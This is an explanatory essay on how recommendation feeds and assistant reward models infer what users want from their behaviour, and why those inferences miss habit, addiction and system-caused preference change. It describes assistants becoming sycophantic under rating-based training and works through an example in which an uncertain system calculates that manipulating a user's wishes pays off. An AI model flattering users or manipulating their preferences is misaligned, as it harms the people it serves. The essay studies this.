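# How machine learning systems model human behaviour, and why the models miss influence, habit and addiction

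## How machine learning systems model their users

A user model is any representation, written by hand or learned from data, that a system uses to predict or interpret what a person does or wants. Recommendation feeds use these models to rank posts and videos, and AI companies use them to train assistants. For example, a person might open a short-video app in bed, meaning to stay ten minutes, then watch forty videos over an hour and wish they had gone to sleep. The app logs forty plays, most of them to the end, and its ranking model learns from them as forty successes. The log would look the same if the person had enjoyed every minute.

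*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) collected people's ratings of how much they regretted 1,445 sessions on social media apps. Regret correlated more strongly with the gap between the time people had meant to spend and the time they felt they had spent (0.48) than with the length of the session (0.20). The same people rated both regret and the gap, which may inflate the first correlation. Still, an app can time a session to the second but usually has no record of what the person intended, so it lacks the better predictor of regret.

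*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) drew on 34,000 smartphone screenshots and found that recommended content was the most regretted of seven kinds of activity. Instagram users tended to start with messages and posts from accounts they followed, then drift towards recommendations after about a minute, while TikTok users saw a high proportion of recommended videos from the start. Once the researchers controlled for intention, time spent and activity, the difference in regret between apps narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

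User models appear in three places: the predictor inside a feed, the reward model behind an assistant, and the simulated users that developers use to train and test both.

### Feeds: many predictions, one score

A feed has far more posts to offer than anyone can read, so it has to put them in order. A predictor trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate post, how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. A formula then turns the estimates into one number:

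$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives to that action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the two steps differ in kind. Predicting a reply is a forecast, which can turn out right or wrong, while deciding how much a reply is worth is a judgment by the platform.

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code for its "For You" feed and describes a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. (Engagement means measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, session length and return visits.) On 13 August 2026 X added the weights it uses, which Antipov (2026) lists at length in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X has since changed some of them, and Mick gives the newer values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's thread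 on the code release of early December 2026.

| What the viewer might do | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on it | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send it by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
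| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Suppose the predictor gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 20% chance of clicking on it, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.1% chance of pressing "not interested" (invented figures). With the December weights, those four terms come to 0.0708 + 0.0548 + 0.0200 − 0.0557, or about 0.09. The full sum has more terms. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The system then adjusts the result, for example by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75.

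The weights multiply probabilities, and people often misread them as multiplying counts. After the August release, a rumour spread that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure that comes from dividing their weights, 234 by 0.5. X's developers added a comment to the code correcting this. Antipov explains that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight it would hardly change the score.

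The published numbers also may not apply to every user. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the code X released in 2025, found that the company set production values at runtime and could vary them between experiment groups. The 2026 release is much more complete, but some parameters still depend on the experiment group. X also held back the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

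For the person with the forty videos, the terms that matter most are those for viewing time. These appeared to be missing when Twitter first published its ranking code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed their absence, out of concern that a feed tuned to such involuntary signals would promote trashy content that people cannot help staring at. By August 2026 the formula gave 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so in raw arithmetic 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that better predicts viewing time and another that identifies posts people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

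TikTok's formula seems to have kept the same form for years. A document leaked in 2021 included an equation, which Gizmodo reprinted, that adds up four products, one each for likes, comments, playtime and whether the viewer plays the video at all. Press reports didn't define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* gives the natural interpretation, that each product is a predicted action multiplied by the value the company places on it.

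Because the score is a weighted sum, any reaction can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate, which Li and Gao call engagement fungibility. At X's August weights, raising the probability of a like by ten percentage points added as much to a post's score as raising the probability of a reply by one point, however few replies the post was likely to get. X does patch the formula where people exploit it. It now labels posts that solicit replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards those posts' scores, though Mick could not confirm that this exclusion is active. No action in the table records whether the viewer was glad afterwards to have seen a post. The closest is "not interested", which viewers can press on each video they watch.

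### Assistants: a reward learned from choices

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude writes answers instead of ranking posts, and its user model is used mainly during training. The developer shows human raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer, so that the answers raters prefer tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers. The reward model scores the answers at this stage because people could not read every answer the assistant produces during training.

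Developers can also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users give to answers. Raters usually follow written guidelines and judge strangers' conversations, while users judge answers about their own lives or work, often within seconds and before acting on them. Flattering advice may earn a thumbs-up as easily as helpful advice, so training on these ratings can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

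To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, r_j)}$$

The reward of option $i$ is $r_i$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always take the option with the highest reward. With only two options, the rule can run backwards, from observed choices to the gap in reward:

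$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{P(A)}{1 - P(A)}$$

Say raters choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1, the usual convention. The odds are 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.3 is about 2. So the reward gap is about 2. (The data fix only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. With $\beta$ at 2, the same choices would imply a gap of 1.)

Now suppose A is "watch another video", B is "put the phone down", and the person chooses A 88% of the time. The same calculation again gives watching a value 2 higher than stopping. But suppose that on reflection the person would rather stop, by a margin of 1, and that an urge they would gladly be rid of adds 3 to the pull of the next video. The net pull towards watching is then −1 + 3 = 2, so the person watches 88% of the time, and the rule still implies that they want to watch.

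Changing $\beta$ does not help, because the parameter only allows for mistakes that scatter on both sides of what the person wants, and a compulsion pushes the same way every time. For any positive $\beta$, the rule assigns the higher reward to whichever of two options the person picks more than half the time. More such data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Researchers have proved that choices alone cannot, in general, separate a wish from a systematic failure to act on it.

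### Simulated users

Testing a new feed or assistant on real people is slow and sometimes risky, so developers often use simulated users instead. A simulated user is now usually a language model given a written description of a person to imitate, including their age, their problem and perhaps their mood. It talks with the assistant and may also rate the answers. Experiments are needed to show how closely simulated users resemble people. A system trained on a simulated user can't learn about any behaviour the simulation leaves out.

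Simpler simulations make the omissions easy to see. Li and Gao tested scoring rules for X in a simulation of 50,000 users sampled from people who had posted about the 2024 US election. They rebuilt the ranker, used its score to set how widely each post circulated, and multiplied that exposure by the predicted chance of a like, repost, reply or quote to get the expected response. They then compared the usual weighted sum with a rule that lowers a post's score when it is unlikely to draw replies and quotes, which they treat as the more thoughtful reactions. At a strict setting, the new rule cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility sources by about 8%. When they changed only the weights, 74.3% of the 2,083 combinations widened the gap in favour of those sources.

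The simulation is informative as a comparison of two formulas, and its simulated exposure came close to the impressions that real posts had received. But the simulated users' features never change, and the ranker does not retrain on their behaviour, so the result covers a single step. Results were identical with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 users, which suggests that individual users have very little effect on the results. The simulated users cannot tire of a feed, form a routine or acquire a new taste, so a rule that encouraged any of these would score the same as one that did not.

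### What the models take for granted

Most user models of all three kinds assume that people's choices show their wishes, that those wishes stay fixed, and that the system only observes them.

Economists know the first as revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) write in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that it is "ubiquitous in the way user models are built". They compare a platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might be exactly right. The host can make this mistake without being greedy, and in their model the platform's only goal is to make its users happy.

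Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which weighs whether to stay. In their model, the assumption that longer sessions mean happier users is correct when the impulsive self is absent. Companies have also begun to ask people directly what they want to see. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a Facebook feature that lets people answer in their own words. The company still combines those answers with what its ranking system infers from likes, comments, viewing and "thousands of other signals".

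In practice, the assumption of fixed wishes is subtler, because feeds do adapt to changes in what people watch. X's system, as JOPR describes it, combines a lasting representation of each viewer with their recent activity, so someone who moves from cooking videos to boxing will soon see more boxing. But such a system typically doesn't model why the change happened. It revises its estimate in the same way whether the person's taste has changed or the old estimate was wrong.

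The assumption that the system only observes is the hardest of the three to defend. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, the data train the algorithm, the algorithm selects what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour. The app picked all forty videos, and the next version of the model will be trained on how the person responded to them. Researchers have mathematical models of this loop, but the design of AI systems "only sometimes accounts" for it, according to *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2025).

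The third assumption leaves out influence, which is a change in a person's beliefs, preferences or feelings caused by the system's own actions. If a feed keeps showing someone true-crime videos until they acquire a taste for them, the log will look as though they had that taste all along. Preference shift is the wider term for any change over time in what a person prefers, whatever the cause, including a new baby or a new job. Every preference shift breaks the assumption of fixed wishes, but only those that the system causes count as influence. Telling them apart requires knowing what the person would have come to want without the system.

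What people do out of habit is not a reliable guide to what they want. A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers after enough repetition, and it persists even when its reward has fallen. Someone who opens an app at every bus stop may do so because of the bus stop, long after the app has stopped being much fun. The Boltzmann rule has no term for how many times a person has done something before, so a model that uses it can only explain the habit by assigning a high reward to opening the app.

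Wanting, the drive to seek an experience, can also differ from liking, the pleasure it gives. People tap on the next video before it plays, so a tap is evidence of wanting. Viewing time reflects both, since people also keep watching in the hope that something better is coming. Neither wanting nor liking is the same as an endorsed preference, which is what a person wants on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. A reader could dispute that choice, because people sometimes feel guilty about harmless fun. Lerman asks only that researchers measure behaviour, preference and value separately and stop using one as a stand-in for another.

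Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite harm and failed attempts to stop. The term is narrower than habit or heavy use, so watching forty videos in one night does not qualify. Addiction breaks the first assumption most completely, because the person wants to stop and has tried and failed. It also strains the second, since the compulsion develops through use. A viewing log records the use but little else in the definition. A failed attempt to stop might appear in the log as a deleted app that the person reinstalls a week later, which the usual engagement measures count as a return visit.

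## What can be learned about people's wishes from their choices alone

Companies have good reasons to learn from behaviour. A feed records it from every visitor at almost no cost, while satisfaction surveys, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, bring in orders of magnitude less data. Behaviour is also hard to fake. A viewer can tick "I love documentaries" on a form in a second, but watching one takes an hour and a half that they could have spent on something else.

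If a user has no impulses, a company can infer what they value from what they do. Such a user opens an app only when an average item is worth more to them than whatever else they could be doing, and leaves when they have had enough. If a change to the feed makes their sessions longer, they have found more items worth having. The company can therefore show two versions of the feed to random groups of users and correctly choose the one with longer sessions, provided the items in both are about equally valuable.

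Economists have long tried to recover people's preferences from their choices, and computer scientists do something similar in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a problem the two fields share. A choice depends on how much a person values the outcomes, what they believe will happen, and how much weight they give to the future, and choices alone don't determine all three, even if the person is perfectly rational. Someone who watches one more video at midnight may love the video, believe that they will sleep well anyway, or care little about tomorrow. Researchers can make progress when they know one of these. In tennis, for example, they can assume that a server wants to win the game, and so infer what professionals believe about how each serve affects their chances.

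Suppose that beliefs and the weight on the future are both known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that many reward functions still fit the same behaviour equally well:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the person's situation, $a$ is their action, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\gamma$ is the weight on the future, and $\Phi$ is any score attached to situations. The bonus for arriving in a situation cancels the penalty for leaving it, so $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same choices. The difference between $r$ and $r'$ may matter once the app changes, because a bonus that cancelled under the old design may not cancel under the new one.

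A person who is still finding out what suits them reveals less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who makes mistakes at first but does about as well as possible in the long run. In general, their behaviour shows only which action they like best in each situation, not how they rank the others. Recovering the full ranking requires a stronger assumption about how they choose, such as the Boltzmann rule.

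### One behaviour, three explanations

Observers can clear up much of the ambiguity about what a rational agent wants by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this does not work when the agent may be irrational.

In the most favourable case, the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching them would add nothing. The observer must still split the policy into a reward function, which represents the person's wishes, and a planner, which turns those wishes into actions. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly that behaviour.

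Take a person who always taps on the next video at bedtime. Here are three compatible explanations:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How they act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | To tap on the next video | They do what they most want |
| Perverse | Not to tap on it | They do what they least want |
| Routine | Nothing at all | They follow a fixed rule: at bedtime, tap |

An observer can construct all three explanations for any policy. In the rational explanation, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and assumes a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The perverse explanation changes the 1 to -1 and assumes a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward. In the routine explanation, the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner outputs the policy whatever the reward is.

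All three predict the same taps in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. Most people would say that the person wants to sleep but finds the next video hard to resist. That explanation also fits, but the data don't favour it over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in two lines that every possible reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner.

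A system that tries to help a person may serve them badly if it infers their wishes only from their behaviour. Regret here means the value that a course of action loses compared with the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the system's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

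### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would help to infer people's wishes from their choices. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has four steps.

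1. Any compatible explanation is enough to generate the policy: run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. Each of the three explanations in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code.
3. All three are therefore close to the minimum length, and a preference for simplicity cannot exclude them.
4. Reversing the sign of the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols. Every explanation, including the correct one, therefore has a mirror image of about the same length with exactly opposite wishes.

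The argument holds only for a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation has the shortest code, but they would have to know that explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably longer than the three in the table. It would have to record, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Judgments about what counts as rational differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument.

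These points are weaker than the four steps. An accurate account of a person's wishes and biases might be the shortest way to generate their behaviour even if it is very long, provided those wishes and biases produce the behaviour. The same reasoning would also count against physics. "Things happen as they happen" fits every observation, but nobody expects simplicity to favour it over the laws of motion.

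The mirror-image explanation survives this objection. Favouring simple explanations might lead an observer to the right parts of a person's mind, but it barely helps distinguish "wants to sleep and often fails" from the explanation that reverses both the wish and how the person acts on it. Two theories in physics that make identical predictions can usually coexist without harm, but these two explanations have opposite implications for whether a feed should play the next video.

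### What an observer has to assume

People judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must be relying on something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which wishes are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that cannot come from observation. Any proposal to infer mental states from behaviour needs such assumptions. The Boltzmann rule is one, and Kleinberg and colleagues' choice to side with the reflective self is another.

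A poker example shows the effect of such an assumption. Alice holds a full house, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand, instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and have concluded from his manner that he has the stronger hand. Her call is consistent with both rewards, even though they are exact opposites.

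Alice's reasoning would show which case applies, because she estimates her chances from the cards in one and from Bob's behaviour in the other. But even an observer who could look inside her head would have to know which part of it represents the cards. In practice, friends would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand and draw on what they already assume about people.

Manipulation raises the same difficulty. If an advertisement pressures someone into buying a product, the purchase could mean that they now want it, or that the advertisement overrode their judgment without changing their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides a person when it puts them in a situation where their actions lead to high regret, as measured by their own reward function. Applying this definition requires already knowing that reward function.

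A system that is merely unsure may even choose to manipulate. Say it could leave a person alone, which is worth 10 by their original wishes. Or it could implant a new wish that is very easy to satisfy, worth 100 if the new wish is really the person's own, while the original wishes drop to 8. If the system gives the first view a probability of just 5%, manipulation has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6, and it wins. (The figures are invented, but the formula is Armstrong and Mindermann's.)

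### What raters do not notice

Reward models for assistants depend on comparisons by human raters, and raters miss things. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds this to the usual rule for turning choices into scores:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in value that a rater would find after careful thought. $\beta$ measures how much attention this comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default pull, for example towards the first answer or the more familiar format. When raters split evenly, the comparison may be hard, in Xing's terms, because the answers are close or because the difference is hidden. Under the usual rule, an even split means that the answers are equally good, but a fluent answer with a subtle error could split the vote just as two good answers would.

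Comparisons alone can't separate value, attention and defaults, and uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose, in an example modelled on one in the paper, that answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A is better because of its careful reasoning, which few raters check, while B beats C on something visible, such as layout. Raters choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% and B over C 62.2%, so the majority is right in every pair. But after 1,000 comparisons of each pair, A has about 1,050 wins and B about 1,097. When each pair is compared equally often, answers with more total wins get higher fitted scores, so the reward model ranks B first.

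More labels would not fix this, and each label carries little information when attention is low. The number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, so half the attention requires four times as many.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The votes contained more cycles than chance would produce. In a cycle, model A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, which no single score per model can represent. Uneven attention could produce these cycles, but so could differences in taste between voters, so the result does not establish uneven attention. A second dataset, on judgments about images and other percepts, gives more direct support, because the time people took to answer provided information about the size of the difference between the options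 that a single choice did not.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on preferences can produce useful systems, but that the learned reward measures people's welfare only if there is a separate reason to interpret it that way.

### How much damage a wrong model does

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters how much its errors distort the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that small errors in the model can, in the worst case, lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

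In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues show this for any recorded behaviour in which the actions vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However small the allowed gap between the assumed person and the real one, they can construct a person who stays within it in every situation and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions. If a driver turned the wheel by 10.3 degrees, the invented driver favours 10.3 degrees but has no such preference for 10.2 or 10.4. Real people are unlikely to behave like this.

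The encouraging result puts a limit on the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters and the true ones. The right side contains the average divergence between the real person's behaviour, $\pi^*$, and the model's prediction, $\tilde\pi$. Halving the divergence halves the limit on this squared distance, so better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want.

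The limit holds only if behaviour responds smoothly to reward, where $c$ measures how strongly it responds. Roughly, if someone chooses chocolate over vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which this condition fails.

The limit can also be very loose. For people who are too short-sighted, the paper calculates the limit on the divergence from the number of actions, the largest reward, and the person's actual and assumed weights on the future. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and a person who weights each next step at 0.9 when the model assumes 0.99, the limit is 360, which rules out very little.

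In small grid mazes, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident, and found that small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with the pad's position as the hidden reward. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a model that assumed near-perfect play put the pad in the wrong place. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the model.

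These results assume that the data would pick out a single correct reward if the model of the person were right. Armstrong and Mindermann's objection is more basic, because they argue that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which model is right. In Lunar Lander, the researchers knew where the pad was, so they could see the error shrink. A company has no such way to check its estimate of what users want from a feed. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the limit when its condition fails could get a catastrophically bad estimate without knowing it.

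*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) argues that irrational behaviour sometimes reveals more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does. In its simulation of merging traffic, a driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars in much the same way whether or not they love speed. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if they love speed and merges normally if they don't, so a watcher can tell which kind of driver they are seeing.

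The simulated driver had one of four possible reward functions. Identifying the right one takes 1.386 units of information (the natural logarithm of 4). Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead supplied 0.004 units, while watching one who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.696, about half the amount needed. Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. Seven of them, at one or more strengths, revealed more about the reward function than full rationality did.

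The benefit depends on knowing how people are irrational. When Chan and colleagues modelled biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inference could be worse than the guess they started with before observing any behaviour. A model that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann model in many cases. Chan and colleagues simulated all the people in the study because, as they explain, nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inference.

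For a feed, this suggests that a rough model of impulse may be better than none. Someone who sets a daily time limit on an app shows the company that they expect to overuse it, since a fully rational user would not need the limit. The company can interpret the limit this way only if it already assumes that people sometimes act against their own wishes.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues build that assumption into a model with four quantities. An item in the feed has an average value $\bar v$ to the reflective self while that self is still interested. $W$ is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$, which they call the span of the content. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, and when it does, the impulsive self moves on to the next item before the reflective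 self can decide whether to leave. They call $p$ moreishness, after food that makes people want one more bite.

A session then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested and gains $\bar v - W$ per item, for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. In the second it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. This phase lasts an average of $p/(1-p)$ items, which are worth nothing and cost $W$ each. Adding the phases gives:

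$$\text{items per session} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. It works out the expected net value of a visit, taking the impulsive self into account, and stays away if that value is negative.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the alternative is worth 1, and the span is 0.8. The first phase lasts five items and gains 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5. With moreishness at 0.5, the second phase adds one item and loses 1. The table shows the effect of increasing only the content's moreishness.

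| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Net value to the user | Does a far-sighted user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +2.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 6 | +1.5 | Yes |
| 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.8 | 9 | −1.5 | No |

From 0.5 to 0.8, the session grows from six items to nine, while its value falls from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 1.5. But a user views nine items only if they still come, for example because they expect the old feed and don't realise how moreish the new one is. A far-sighted user quits, and their engagement drops to zero.

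A company that tunes the feed on far-sighted users would therefore stop raising moreishness just before they leave. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value from visiting reaches zero. In this example, the peak comes at a moreishness of about 0.71, with sessions of 7.5 items and engagement a quarter higher than at 0.5. The company would see engagement grow steadily and then users suddenly leave, which resembles the way heavy users sometimes announce that they are deleting their accounts.

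The company could have reached the same average session length of 7.5 items in a way that was better for the user. If moreishness had stayed at 0.5 and the span had risen from 0.8 to about 0.85, the first phase would have lasted 6.5 items and the user would have netted 2.25.

The full distribution of session lengths would not help either. The lengths of the two phases follow the same kind of distribution, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$, so swapping $q$ and $p$ leaves the distribution of total lengths unchanged. Suppose an item is worth 4 and the alternative 1. A feed with a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.5 gives the user 14 per session, while one with a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.8 gives them 2. Far-sighted users visit both, and the two logs of session lengths would look alike however many sessions the company recorded.

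### Chips, salad and everything between

Companies control moreishness only indirectly, by choosing features of the content such as topic, length or format. Each choice results in a particular combination of moreishness, span and value. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations a company can achieve. Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of this set.

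If better content raises only span and value, engagement and value rise together, and the case for revealed preference holds. If content varies only in moreishness, as in the table, every increase in engagement leaves the user worse off. A mix of the two is probably more common, since gripping videos are often enjoyable too.

Suppose an item's value rises with moreishness, from 1.5 at zero towards 2.5, with the span still at 0.8 and the alternative at 1. By the paper's formulas, the user does best at a moreishness of about 0.55, where sessions average 6.2 items and net 4.0. Content with no moreishness would net only 2.5, so removing everything tempting would do users a disservice. But a company that maximises engagement would raise moreishness to about 0.87, where sessions last nearly 12 items and the user nets zero.

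Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The second difference can arise even when users never act on impulse.

They also prove that engagement is safe to use if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, average values all lie within 0.05 of 1.5, and a user's ideal sessions last about five items. If the system maximises engagement, that user loses at most about 0.6 out of a possible 2.5. A library of recorded lectures might meet these conditions, but a short-video feed that draws on millions of creators probably does not. Nobody has measured such a feed's moreishness in this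 sense.

A company can get some information about which kind of content it has:

- **Surveys.** If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.
- **Visitor numbers.** Longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest that the feed is holding people who come and driving others away.
- **Breaks.** If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a pause, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.
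- **Autoplay.** If automatic playback lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Three of these four are records of behaviour, so behaviour can reveal more than session length does. But to read each one this way, we have to assume that there are two selves and that the reflective one counts. Without that assumption, a user who leaves at a break might just have been annoyed by the interruption.

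In a version of the model where the user picks from several previews on screen, each preview is another chance to tempt the impulsive self. If each preview does so with probability 0.2, a row of five tempts the user 67% of the time. Although more options also help the reflective self find something good, the best number for the user is usually smaller than the number that maximizes engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

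The model is theoretical and was not fitted to usage data. It assumes that users can predict how much a visit will be worth, and that neither the content nor the user changes along the way. Moreishness is also narrower than addiction, because in the model past use does not affect how much the user gains or suffers later.

### How far ahead a user has to look

The user in that model can only use the feed as it is or stop using it. In practice, people also try to train their feeds by skipping what they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this succeeds.

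Again, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The feed chooses between two kinds of item. Everyone spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more value from the other. Shirali's example is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Another is a therapy chatbot whose affirming style prolongs conversations and delays progress. The algorithm is designed for long engagement. It starts with an estimate of the user's type and updates it each time the user accepts or declines an item.

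To change the algorithm's behaviour, the user has to decline tempting items often enough that, on average, those items hold their attention for less time than better ones. If a tempting item holds them for 20 minutes and a better one for 10, they must decline tempting items more than half the time. Each time they decline, they miss whatever enjoyment the item would have given, and the better recommendations come only later.

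When many users share the same wish, modest refusals are enough. When most others like the tempting items, the user has to refuse them every time, and this is worthwhile only if the user looks far enough ahead:

$$\text{horizon} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

Here $r_a$ is the value of a tempting item to the user, $r_b$ is the value of a better one, and the horizon is roughly the number of future interactions the user considers. If the tempting item is worth half as much as the better one, the horizon must exceed two interactions. At 90% it must exceed ten, and at 99% a hundred. A user with a shorter horizon accepts every tempting item, and the algorithm keeps serving them. In Shirali's words, the algorithm then "effectively aligns her to its own objective".

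The longest horizons arise when the user values the two items almost equally, so each bad recommendation does little harm. The losses still add up, because a short-sighted user keeps getting bad recommendations, whereas a far-sighted user accepts a fixed loss at the start and then gets what they want.

A small button can let users signal their wishes without refusing every tempting item, provided that pressing it takes a little effort, brings them no benefit and can be detected by the algorithm. In the 90% case, with the 20-minute and 10-minute items, the required horizon falls from ten interactions to six if the effort of pressing is equivalent to 5% of a better item's value. X's "not interested" button works in a similar way, though Shirali's result requires an algorithm that interprets the press correctly.

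Other assumptions in the model also favour the user. From the start, users know exactly what each kind of item is worth to them, and the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Each user's interests also stay fixed for the whole session, so the model leaves out feeds that change what their users want.

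## Mathematical models of preferences that a system can change

A feed that gives someone a taste for true-crime videos also changes the standard that person uses to judge the feed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues model systems whose actions can change what their users want, and ask what such a system should aim for, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

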